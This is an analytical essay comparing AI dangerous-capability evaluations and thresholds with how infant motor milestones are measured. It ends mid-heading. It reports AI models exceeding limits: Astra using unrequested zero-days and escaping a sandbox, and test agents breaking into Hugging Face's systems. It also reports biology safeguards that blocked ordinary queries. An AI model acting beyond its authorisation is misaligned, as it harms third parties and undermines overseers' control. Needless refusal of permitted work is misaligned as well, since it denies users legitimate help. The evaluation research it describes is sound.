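By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.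 It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

A working attack of this kind is very specific evidence, because a model without the skill is unlikely to produce one by luck. OpenAI could test for the dangerous ability directly, on its own machines, without harming anyone. But it still had to extrapolate, because the definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems and the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. If Astra had failed, OpenAI would have learned much less, since another team with better tools might have succeeded soon afterwards.

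The safeguards changed along with the evidence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It had also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

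OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and judged the safeguards sufficient for release four days later. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Only a small group of testers would initially get access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

By then OpenAI had decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the document dated from 2023, and models were approaching or reaching capability levels that OpenAI had only imagined when it wrote the document. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover training and deployment together and to account for the environments in which models operate.

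An accident some weeks earlier had shown why the environment mattered, when agents running one of OpenAI's own cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The existing framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. A model below that level had therefore done real damage before release, when the framework did not require those safeguards. OpenAI did not describe the failure this way, but it suggests that better tests alone would not have fixed the framework.

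### The November judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has had to make its biology decisions without a demonstration like Astra's. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the testing report published with the model), Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again acknowledging "some uncertainty".

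Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Its system card, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two research scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people working without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions, up from 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in the time allowed without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

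Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on such documents, agreed with the conclusion but doubted the method. Each model scores somewhat higher than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the increase is enough, without having said beforehand what score would be enough. He argued that someone will eventually find a way round the failures that hold these models back, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

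His objection is stronger than it may look, because the labour saved nearly doubled from one model to the next while feasibility stayed low. If low feasibility is keeping Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, a single improvement in judgement could put a later model above it, and the steady rise in labour saved would give little warning of this.

An outside review of the previous model's assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found other weaknesses. It also agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but pointed out that the decision depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic had not reported any outside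 check of its biology conclusions, although it had arranged one for other risks.

### The missing reference standard

To measure the sensitivity of a questionnaire for parents, researchers gather children whom a full assessment has already found to have a delay and count how many the questionnaire flags. Nobody can do this for a test of whether an AI model could help create a new biological weapon, because there is no set of models independently known to have that ability.

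*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* calls it highly unethical to test a model directly by letting people try to make a weapon with its help. It concludes that developers can only ever measure proxies, such as knowledge, planning or success at part of the task. Anthropic judges that several of its models have reached its lower biological threshold, for known weapons, but it based those judgements on the same kinds of test. They therefore can't provide an independent check on whether the tests are accurate.

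Without models known to have a dangerous ability, developers cannot directly measure a test's sensitivity, which makes a negative result hard to interpret. Suppose that half of new models have the ability and that the test has a specificity of 80%. If its sensitivity is 95%, a model that the test does not flag has a 6% chance of having the ability. If its sensitivity is 40%, the chance is 43%. Without knowing the sensitivity, a developer cannot tell which chance applies.

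A few known cases would provide only limited evidence of a test's sensitivity. If a test has flagged all *n* known cases, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. That lower limit is 5% with one case and 74% with ten, and it takes 59 cases to reach 95%. Astra was OpenAI's first case at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but successive models from one company share much of their design and training.

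Specificity is easier to study because many old models plainly could not have helped anyone build a weapon. But these are easy cases, and a test that leaves a weak model from 2020 unflagged may still give false alarms on a strong one just below the threshold. Medical researchers face the same problem if they try a test only on the very ill and the perfectly healthy.

Paediatricians can also wait and see how a child develops. With an AI model, a catastrophe would confirm the ability only after the harm was done, and years without one would prove little, because safeguards might have stopped an attack or nobody might have tried. This is the largest difference between the two fields. The reference standard for children is imperfect, but researchers can use it to find their mistakes.

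The lack of a standard also makes it easier to argue that a model hasn't crossed a threshold for novel weapons than that it has. A company needs evidence covering the whole path to a weapon to show that the model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or doubtful step is enough to show that it hasn't. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that this favours a verdict of "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest.

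Financial incentives add to that bias. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

### Acting before the answer is clear

One response is to add the safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while unsure whether the model needed them. In 2026 it went further and blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5, the widely available version of Mythos 5, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains.

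The safeguards also blocked people with ordinary questions about biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. METR regards this kind of adjustment as a reason to start building safeguards early, because they take months to build and developers can refine them through use.

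Precaution of this sort is probably the best available remedy, because a company can take it without settling a question that its tests cannot resolve. Its weakness is that the company decides each time whether to be cautious. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on quantities that developers can measure, such as how long a task takes or how much human correction the model needs. For example, before testing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could have announced that it would apply a particular safeguard if the model saved 12 working days. That would have answered Mowshowitz's question about which number counts, although someone would still have had to justify choosing 12.

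Another remedy is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. The developer then has to argue for safety, and an inconclusive test no longer counts in favour of release.

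A claim that a model's safeguards will hold is easier to check than a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Showing that the ability is absent requires a test with known sensitivity, and no such test exists yet. To check safeguards, testers can write thousands of requests that they know to be harmful and count how many the model refuses. OpenAI's 91.5% for Astra is a figure of this type, in effect the sensitivity of one layer of protection. It covers only the attacks that OpenAI thought to include, and real attackers will invent others. Still, researchers can measure this sensitivity and try to improve it, which nobody can yet do for a test of whether a model could help make a new weapon.

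The harshest critics think companies claim to know far more than they do. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They argue that a test result shows the least a model can do, while several companies treat it as the most. They found that none of the five frameworks adequately allowed for false negatives or provided for assigning probabilities. To illustrate the overconfidence, they added words they thought were missing from the companies' sentences, changing safeguards "appropriate" for a model to safeguards the company *believed* to be appropriate.

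Companies have since become more candid about uncertainty. They now use phrases like "cannot rule out" and "some uncertainty", which is roughly what Collman and colleagues wanted, but they still don't give the probabilities that risk thresholds would require. Collman and colleagues point out that NASA publishes estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the levels that would make it stop. They want AI companies to do the same, even when the number is a guess.

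Reporting a single figure would overstate what anyone knows, but reporting a range would be honest. A company that wrote "between 6% and 43%" would be admitting that its test had not ruled the capability out, and readers could ask why it was releasing the model.

A test score can be a lower bound on what a model can do and may still overstate the harm that people can do with it. By mid-2025, models were outscoring virologists on written questions, yet the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core laboratory tasks no more often with AI than without it. A developer that treated every high score as proof of danger would have been wrong about those novices, though perhaps not about more skilled people.

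Outside checks would help with both kinds of error, but they remain rare. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's current policy requires independent review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, so the company largely judges its own work. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. By contrast, a paediatrician who refers a child hands the decision to a specialist who gains nothing from a particular diagnosis.

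## When a skill counts as acquired, and whether skills come in a fixed order

A note that a child "walked at 12 months" might mean that she took her first few steps at that age, that she was walking every day, or that she could also walk on grass and a sloping pavement. Those stages can be weeks apart. AI thresholds have the same ambiguity. A model may have completed a dangerous task once, may complete it on most attempts, or may complete it in real conditions as well as in the test. If a developer reports only that the model "can" do the task, readers can't tell which of these it means.

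### Daily records of infants' skills

Most researchers who date motor milestones see each baby every few weeks or months. For *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) had the parents of 11 babies fill in a checklist every evening. It listed 32 skills, such as crawling, standing for three seconds without support and walking more than three metres, and the parents marked those the baby had shown that day. Most kept this up until several weeks after the baby could walk. After discarding records with too many gaps, the researchers had 261 records, each tracking one skill in one baby.

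Only 15.7% of the records showed a clean switch from absent to present. In the rest, the skill came and went, changing 3 to 72 times, or about 13 on average. One baby stood alone every day after first doing so, while another went back and forth 21 times over several weeks.

Parents' mistakes probably do not explain these day-to-day changes. Eight of the babies had parents who were professors or doctoral students in psychology or anthropology. Also, a parent who had seen a skill one day would be more likely to tick it wrongly the next day than to miss it, which would hide changes. Adolph and colleagues suggest that a baby learning a skill is working at the limit of her ability, so she succeeds on some days and fails on others. Eleven babies from educated families cannot show how common the pattern is, but it appeared in every baby and every skill.

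The researchers then deleted days from the records to imitate less frequent visits. *Sampling Development* (Adolph and Robinson, 2011) reports that even testing every second day cut the share of changes detected from 100% to 57%. With weekly visits, 51% of the variable records looked like a single clean switch, and with monthly visits 91% did, so infrequent testing can make babies seem to acquire skills suddenly when they don't.

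To date a skill's onset, the researchers needed a rule for when it had settled. They kept a running total for each skill:

today's total = 0.8 × yesterday's total + 1 if the baby showed the skill today

A baby who shows the skill every day approaches a total of 5. The researchers counted the skill as acquired once the total passed 75% of that, or 3.75, and dated its onset to the start of the rise. A baby starting from zero must show the skill seven days in a row to qualify. A baby who stands every second day never gets above 2.8, so by this rule she never acquires standing.

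Less frequent visits also made the estimated onset less accurate. The average error was about 6 days with weekly visits and 15 days with monthly ones, and the largest was 109 days. With monthly visits, 59% of the estimates were too late, up from 34% with weekly visits, while estimates that were too early did not become more common.

### How often to test a model

Recording a child's new skill two weeks late seldom matters, but when an AI developer is late to recognize a dangerous ability, the model has that ability without added safeguards in the meantime. Waiting for consistent success makes that period longer, because a model that completes an attack in half its attempts is already dangerous.

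Developers have usually tested at intervals. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's main measure of ability, the length of task a model can complete, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it more than triples in six months, so a developer could find a model at half the dangerous level in one test and well past it in the next. The trend comes from successive public models, and progress within a single training run could be faster or slower.

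METR's testing also takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and then checks the runs for cheating.

Adolph and Robinson recommend sampling widely first, then more densely between two stable periods to find out when the change happened. AI developers can do this better than psychologists because they can save copies of a model throughout training and go back to test earlier ones, which is impossible with a child. Repeated testing can also bore a child or teach her the right answer, but a fresh copy of a model isn't affected by earlier tests unless the questions have entered its training data. Saved copies help a developer learn how quickly the ability arrived, but they can't undo anything the model did in the meantime.

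### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

Infrequent measurement makes growth in height look smoother than it is and pass-or-fail skills look more abrupt than they are. Babies' height can jump by as much as 1.65 cm in a day and then stay the same for days or weeks, but growth charts show a smooth curve because researchers measured children every few months.

In 2004, Ganger and Brent re-examined toddlers' vocabulary growth curves and found that most children's word learning sped up gradually. Psychologists had thought that toddlers had a "vocabulary spurt" at about 18 months, when they knew around 50 words, and had proposed large mental changes to explain it. Adolph and colleagues point out that the finding left theories of a sudden mental change with nothing to explain.

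AI researchers had a similar dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some tasks, including arithmetic, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, so a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

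Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. For example, a test might require a ten-symbol answer and give credit only if all ten symbols are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. The score is then 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 11% when it is 80%, 35% when it is 90% and 60% when it is 95%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for the same kind of arithmetic, the improvement was gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

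Later work still found some of the jumps. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with smoother scoring, performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until a model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. That year, Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task could bring out an ability in weaker models, and used this to predict some jumps in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Researchers have since debated jumps on work tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years, and presents new research as overturning that view.

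Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful for setting AI thresholds but not very comforting. An attack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so all-or-nothing scoring measures the harm correctly and the jump in harm is real. Partial credit helps by giving warning of the jump. A developer that measured only completed attacks would see the success rate go from 0.1% to 11%, while one that measured each step would have seen the success rate per step climb from 50% to 80%.

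### Success rates and time horizons

A 75% milestone is based on the share of children who show a skill, which can differ from how reliably each child shows it. Suppose a researcher visits 1,000 toddlers and sees 750 of them walk. Those 750 might always walk and the other 250 never, or every toddler might walk on three days out of four. On a second visit, the same 750 would walk again in the first case, but only about 560 would walk on both days in the second.

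An AI success rate is usually about one system making many attempts, and METR's time horizon is the best-known example. METR first records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can run. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same curve, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains:

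horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The length of task a model is considered able to do depends heavily on the chosen success rate. METR measured GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two figures imply a β of about 0.81, which we can put into the formula to get the other rows of this table.

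| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 12.5 hours (calculated) |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (calculated) |

The last row shows only what the curve implies. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Newer models have much longer horizons, but the horizon at 80% success is still far shorter than at 50%. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours with 50% success, but only tasks that take a little over one hour with 80% success. By November, the leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), although most of the human times in METR's updated task set are estimates.

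The exact figures also depend on the curve fitted to the results. When METR's analyst changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled. The model's actual failures on a few very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

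Uncertainty about how long people take adds to this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is awkward for anyone setting a threshold, because a threshold is a level of capability, and the level is less certain than the rate of progress.

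The success rate that matters depends on the consequences of failure. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* notes that 50% success can transform research work when a person checks the output and keeps the good results, but would be disastrous in a product that goes straight to customers, which needs somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. Many attackers are in the researcher's position. Someone trying to break into a computer can often make ten attempts and needs only one to work. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 89%. A low success rate is a much bigger obstacle for someone growing a virus, who may spend weeks on each attempt and be unable to tell what went wrong.

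Attempts at the same task are not independent, however. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, ten attempts at a task would almost guarantee at least one success. GPT-5 would instead succeed at least once on only about two-thirds of the tasks, because retrying doesn't help with those it always fails. The average success rate therefore reflects variation between tasks, like the variation between children, as well as variation between attempts at the same task.

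OpenAI and Anthropic describe the biological help that would cross their thresholds as "meaningful" or "significant", without specifying a success rate. The thresholds would be clearer if the companies stated both the rate and the number of attempts a likely attacker could make.

Even a skill that is reliable in one setting may not carry over to another. Adolph and Robinson describe how twelve-month-olds who are experienced crawlers can judge which slopes are too steep for them, while children of the same age who have just begun to walk plunge over the edge of impossibly steep ones. Experience in one posture does not seem to help babies judge slopes in the next.

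AI models show a comparable gap between test tasks and office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The six included the two that lead Epoch's capability index, and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates derived from METR's data were 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR figures from scores on another index, but it suggests that a model with a horizon of several hours on tidy tasks can have a horizon of only minutes on the work a company needs done.

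### Fixed stages and skipped steps

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the study of children's thinking for much of the twentieth century, held that thought develops through four stages. Babies know the world through sensation and movement, young children begin to use symbols, schoolchildren reason logically about concrete things, and adolescents reason about abstract ones. Piaget thought that every child goes through these stages in the same order, and that a child at a given stage reasons in a similar way about many problems.

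If he had been entirely right, an examiner could infer a lot from a single task. A child who had reached the third stage on one problem would have reached it on the others, and no child would reach the fourth stage without passing through the third.

Children are less consistent than Piaget's stage theory implies. In his conservation tasks, a child has to recognise that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. Most children understand this for the number of counters in a row some years before they understand it for weight, and for weight before volume. Piaget knew about these gaps, but his theory could not easily explain them. Adolph and colleagues cite work in which individual children alternated between less and more mature answers about volume, although they also cite evidence of sudden, stage-like success on many of Piaget's tasks. Children learning how equations balance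 may give the wrong answer aloud while gesturing the right one. The broad order of Piaget's stages has held up better than the idea that a child's whole way of thinking changes at once.

Crawling is a step that some children skip. The World Health Organization's motor development study, published in 2006, followed 816 children in five countries. About 90% of them reached five milestones, from sitting without support to walking alone, in the same order. Crawling on hands and knees had no fixed place in that order, and 4.3% of the children never did it. Some shuffled along on their bottoms or went straight to standing and walking.

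The CDC left crawling out of its checklists in 2022. On the WHO's figures, about 95% of children crawl at some point, well above the CDC's 75% threshold, so the number who skip it was not in itself a reason to remove it. But a child who doesn't crawl may be perfectly healthy and about to walk. Physical therapists who protested had a fair point that most children do crawl, and that a baby who makes no attempt to move deserves attention. A broader milestone, such as getting across a room by any method, would identify that baby without raising an alarm about a baby who shuffles on its bottom.

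Two boys also skipped a step in older data from Shirley's classic study of babies learning to walk. *Child development with the D-score* reproduces the ages at which 21 of the babies reached each stage. The boys, Martin and Max, went from stepping to walking with help without a separate standing stage. They walked alone at 50 and 54 weeks, well before the group's median of 64. An examiner who treated standing as a required step would have worried about two of the faster walkers.

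Some skills must come in a fixed order because one contains the other. A baby who walks more than three metres has also walked less than three metres, so Adolph and colleagues could fill in the easier item once the harder one was secure. Crawling is not part of walking, and usually comes first only because most babies find it easier.

### Proxy tests as early warning

A proxy test, such as a set of biology questions, gives early warning only if the skill it measures reliably appears before the dangerous one. The gap between the two must also be longer than the time between tests plus the time needed to run the test and put safeguards in place. If a developer tests every three months, takes two weeks to run each test and needs three months to build the safeguards, the gap must be more than six and a half months.

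Models were already doing well on biology questions when the 2025 trial found no gain for novices on the core laboratory tasks. Success on the questions has so far come first, by a long but unknown interval, so it can't show how much time is left before models can help novices with those tasks. The questions may also fail to detect a dangerous model altogether, because a model could skip that step, as a child can walk without having crawled. A specialised model for designing proteins would fail questions about laboratory work, but it might still help an expert who needs no advice on technique.

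Skills come in a more fixed order in cybersecurity. To find and attack an unknown flaw in a browser, a model must be able to exploit flaws, so OpenAI's tests on known flaws measure part of the more dangerous skill. A model that fails these tests even with good tools is unlikely to manage the whole attack. But the order of OpenAI's thresholds was a poor guide to the order of events, since the Hugging Face break-in happened before the company had classified any model as Critical.

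Google's alert thresholds avoid part of the problem if they mark a lower level of the same ability, as walking one metre does for walking three. Their value then depends on how far apart the levels are, which is hard to tell from AI scales. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An alert set at a tenth of the dangerous level could give plenty of warning in one part of the scale and very little in another. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say how large an improvement a given gain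 in score represents.

Automating AI research is the hardest case, because developers don't know which skills must come first. A model plausibly needs good scientific judgement before it can speed up research much. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer relying on these tests for warning would have seen little cause for concern.

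Yet earlier the same month, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is the threshold Anthropic had set. If that estimate is right, AI sped up research this much before models acquired the judgement. This could be because people supply the judgement while models write the code and run the experiments. Judgement would still matter for a model that did research alone, but a developer worried about the pace of research should measure it directly and not wait for models to pass a test of judgement.

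## Whose performance sets the norm

A baby is late only in comparison with other babies, so the age set for a milestone depends on which babies the researchers measured. Karen Adolph, the psychologist behind the daily records of infants' skills, objects to norms under which a third of the world is delayed, another third is accelerated, "and our part of the world is normal".

### The charge of cultural bias

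Critics first question the samples. Like Gesell's work in New Haven, Bayley's long-running project drew on a local sample. It began with a little over 60 white babies from fairly affluent families in Berkeley, according to Science News' *Culture helps shape when babies learn to walk*. Both researchers thought that babies gained motor skills when their bodies had matured enough. If so, babies everywhere would follow much the same timetable, and a small local sample would not be a great problem.

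The critics' next premise is that the way adults handle babies affects when they reach milestones. Between 1972 and 1975 the psychologist Charles Super used Bayley's scale in Kokwet, a farming community in Kenya. Kokwet babies sat, stood and walked about a month earlier than Western babies, but they were slower to lift their heads, roll over and crawl. Their mothers carried them on their backs while working in the fields and gave them exercises to teach them to walk. The mothers also kept them from crawling because of open fires and snakes on the ground. The babies were early at the skills their mothers taught and late at crawling, which their mothers prevented. Faster maturation alone would have made them early at everything.

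Other places show similar effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Culture is Bound to Shape Motor Development* reports that mothers in Kenya and Cameroon often sit babies down without any support. It describes a study in which most five-month-olds there could sit alone, much earlier than babies in the United States, Italy, Korea and Argentina. The Nso people of Cameroon massage and exercise their babies regularly, and the psychologist Heidi Keller found that these babies' motor skills were mostly ahead of those of German babies. The Beng of Ivory Coast discourage walking before a baby's first birthday because they believe an early walker can cause a grandparent's death.

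Groups this far apart differ in many ways besides child-rearing, so a change of habit within one country is better evidence. In the 1990s the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to put babies to sleep on their backs to reduce sudden infant deaths. Babies who slept that way rolled, sat, crawled and stood later than babies who slept on their stomachs, but then caught up. Practice can also help babies learn a skill earlier. A swimming instructor in Reykjavík taught a dozen babies aged three to five months to stand on a hand or a board, although babies usually first stand at about nine months.

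The critics conclude that a late skill may reflect a lack of opportunity rather than a disorder. This doesn't show that any particular late child is healthy, since a Kokwet baby with a muscle disease would also walk late.

### Babies bound in the gahvora

Tajikistan has one of the most restrictive practices researchers have documented. A mother lays her baby on its back in a wooden cradle called a gahvora, over a hole in the mattress, and fits a small external tube that drains urine into a bowl below. She then straightens and binds the baby's legs and arms so that it can move little besides its head. She can breastfeed by leaning over the cradle.

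In *The ties that bind*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2018) measured how common this was. Their Tajik co-workers recruited families with babies aged 1 to 24 months through village clinics, without saying that the study was mainly about the cradle. Of 185 mothers, 182 had used a cradle. The researchers filmed 146 mothers putting their babies in it and asked mothers to recount the previous day hour by hour. Use fell with age, but 20% of the babies aged 12 to 24 months still spent more than 15 hours a day bound.

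Tajik babies sit, crawl and walk late by international norms. About half can sit alone at eight months, compared with 90% in the WHO's standard. At 12 months, 62% are crawling and 9% are walking, while in the WHO's study nearly all were crawling and half were walking. By about the age of four, Tajik children seem to have caught up.

The cradle may not be the whole explanation. These villages are poor, with untreated water and about four hours of electricity a day, and infections and poor nutrition can also delay motor skills. Within the Tajik sample, babies who spent longer in the cradle tended to crawl and walk later, which suggests that the cradle contributes, although parents might also leave less active babies in it for longer. But Tajik 12-month-olds spent about as long in the cradle as American babies spent in high chairs, car seats and pushchairs, and they had about two hours more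 each day to move freely on the floor. So if the cradle is responsible, the cause is probably how tightly it binds babies or the longer hours they spend in it in the early months.

The most important result for a clinician is that the children catch up, because it suggests that late walking in these villages seldom signals a lasting problem with movement. Karasik's team is still studying whether cradling has other effects.

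### The WHO's windows of achievement

The WHO had already run into the problem of a narrow sample with its growth charts. From the late 1970s it recommended an American reference whose figures for children under three came from a single community of European ancestry. *WHO Child Growth Standards* (de Onis, Garza and colleagues, 2006) reports that breastfed babies from well-off homes in northern Europe and North America fell significantly below the charts, as did healthy breastfed babies in Chile, Egypt, Hungary, Kenya and Thailand. A clinician using the charts could mistake a thriving baby for one who was failing to grow.

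The WHO decided to replace this reference, which described how one group of children had grown, with a standard describing how children should grow. The researchers therefore chose children whose circumstances were unlikely to limit their growth, with mothers who breastfed and did not smoke.

The motor part of the study followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. Trained fieldworkers tested each child on six milestones every month from 4 to 12 months of age, and every two months after that, until the child had reached all six or turned two. Mothers kept their own dated records. The researchers used these data to calculate a "window of achievement" for each milestone, from the age by which 1% of children had reached it to the age by which 99% had. *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) gives the windows in the table below. The last column comes from a larger sample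 that de Onis and colleagues used to compare countries.

| Milestone | Window, in months | Share of the variation in age that lies between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting without support | 3.8 to 9.2 | 34.8% |
| Standing with assistance | 4.8 to 11.4 | 13.9% |
| Crawling on hands and knees | 5.2 to 13.5 | 3.5% |
| Walking with assistance | 5.9 to 13.7 | 12.8% |
| Standing alone | 6.9 to 16.9 | 5.5% |
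| Walking alone | 8.2 to 17.6 | 4.3% |

The study supports the critics' view that child-rearing matters. Ghanaian babies sat alone at 156 days on average and Norwegian babies at 211. Fieldworkers reported that Ghanaian mothers often propped their babies upright, while Norwegian paediatric advice discouraged pushing a child to perform. De Onis and colleagues thought these habits were the most likely cause of the difference, though they could not prove it with their data.

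The age at which babies first walked alone varied much less between countries. The average was 359 days in Ghana and 389 in Norway, a small gap compared with the differences among children within each country.

All the children were healthy and grew to similar lengths, so the researchers regarded early Ghanaian sitters and late Norwegian ones as equally normal. They pooled the five countries' data so that the international range would include both, and because leaving out any one country made little difference. Removing Norway lowered the average age of walking alone by five days, and removing the United States raised it by less than one day.

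That last figure counters one of the objections reported in Science News, that the WHO made white American babies the standard of comparison by relying on Bayley's scale. American children were only about one in seven of the larger sample, and removing them barely changed the norm.

A stronger objection is that the study had no site in Central Asia or in other places where researchers had found unusual patterns of motor development. Dropping one of the five countries shows how well the other four agree with it, but can't show the effect of adding a sixth where parents bind their babies. Villar (2018), in *The satisfactory growth and development at 2 years of age*, found that more than 97% of another international group of children fell within the WHO's ranges. But that study also selected healthy mothers, so it provides little evidence about the villages Karasik studied.

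Because the windows are wide, many late babies avoid a false alarm. A Tajik baby who isn't walking at 12 months still has more than five months before the window closes. Karasik estimates that almost half of Tajik babies would be labeled delayed under WHO standards, but the 12-month figures alone can't establish that. Sitting is more worrying because its window closes at 9.2 months, and many of the babies who could not sit at eight months would probably miss it. Sitting also varied more between countries than any other milestone, so clinicians should be most cautious about inferring a disorder when a baby sits late. The WHO researchers recommend using the windows as a signal for further screening, not as a diagnosis.

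Wide windows can also lead clinicians to miss real problems. A child with a real problem who walks at 16 months will be inside the window, so a clinician relying on it alone would do nothing.

### When an item works differently in different groups

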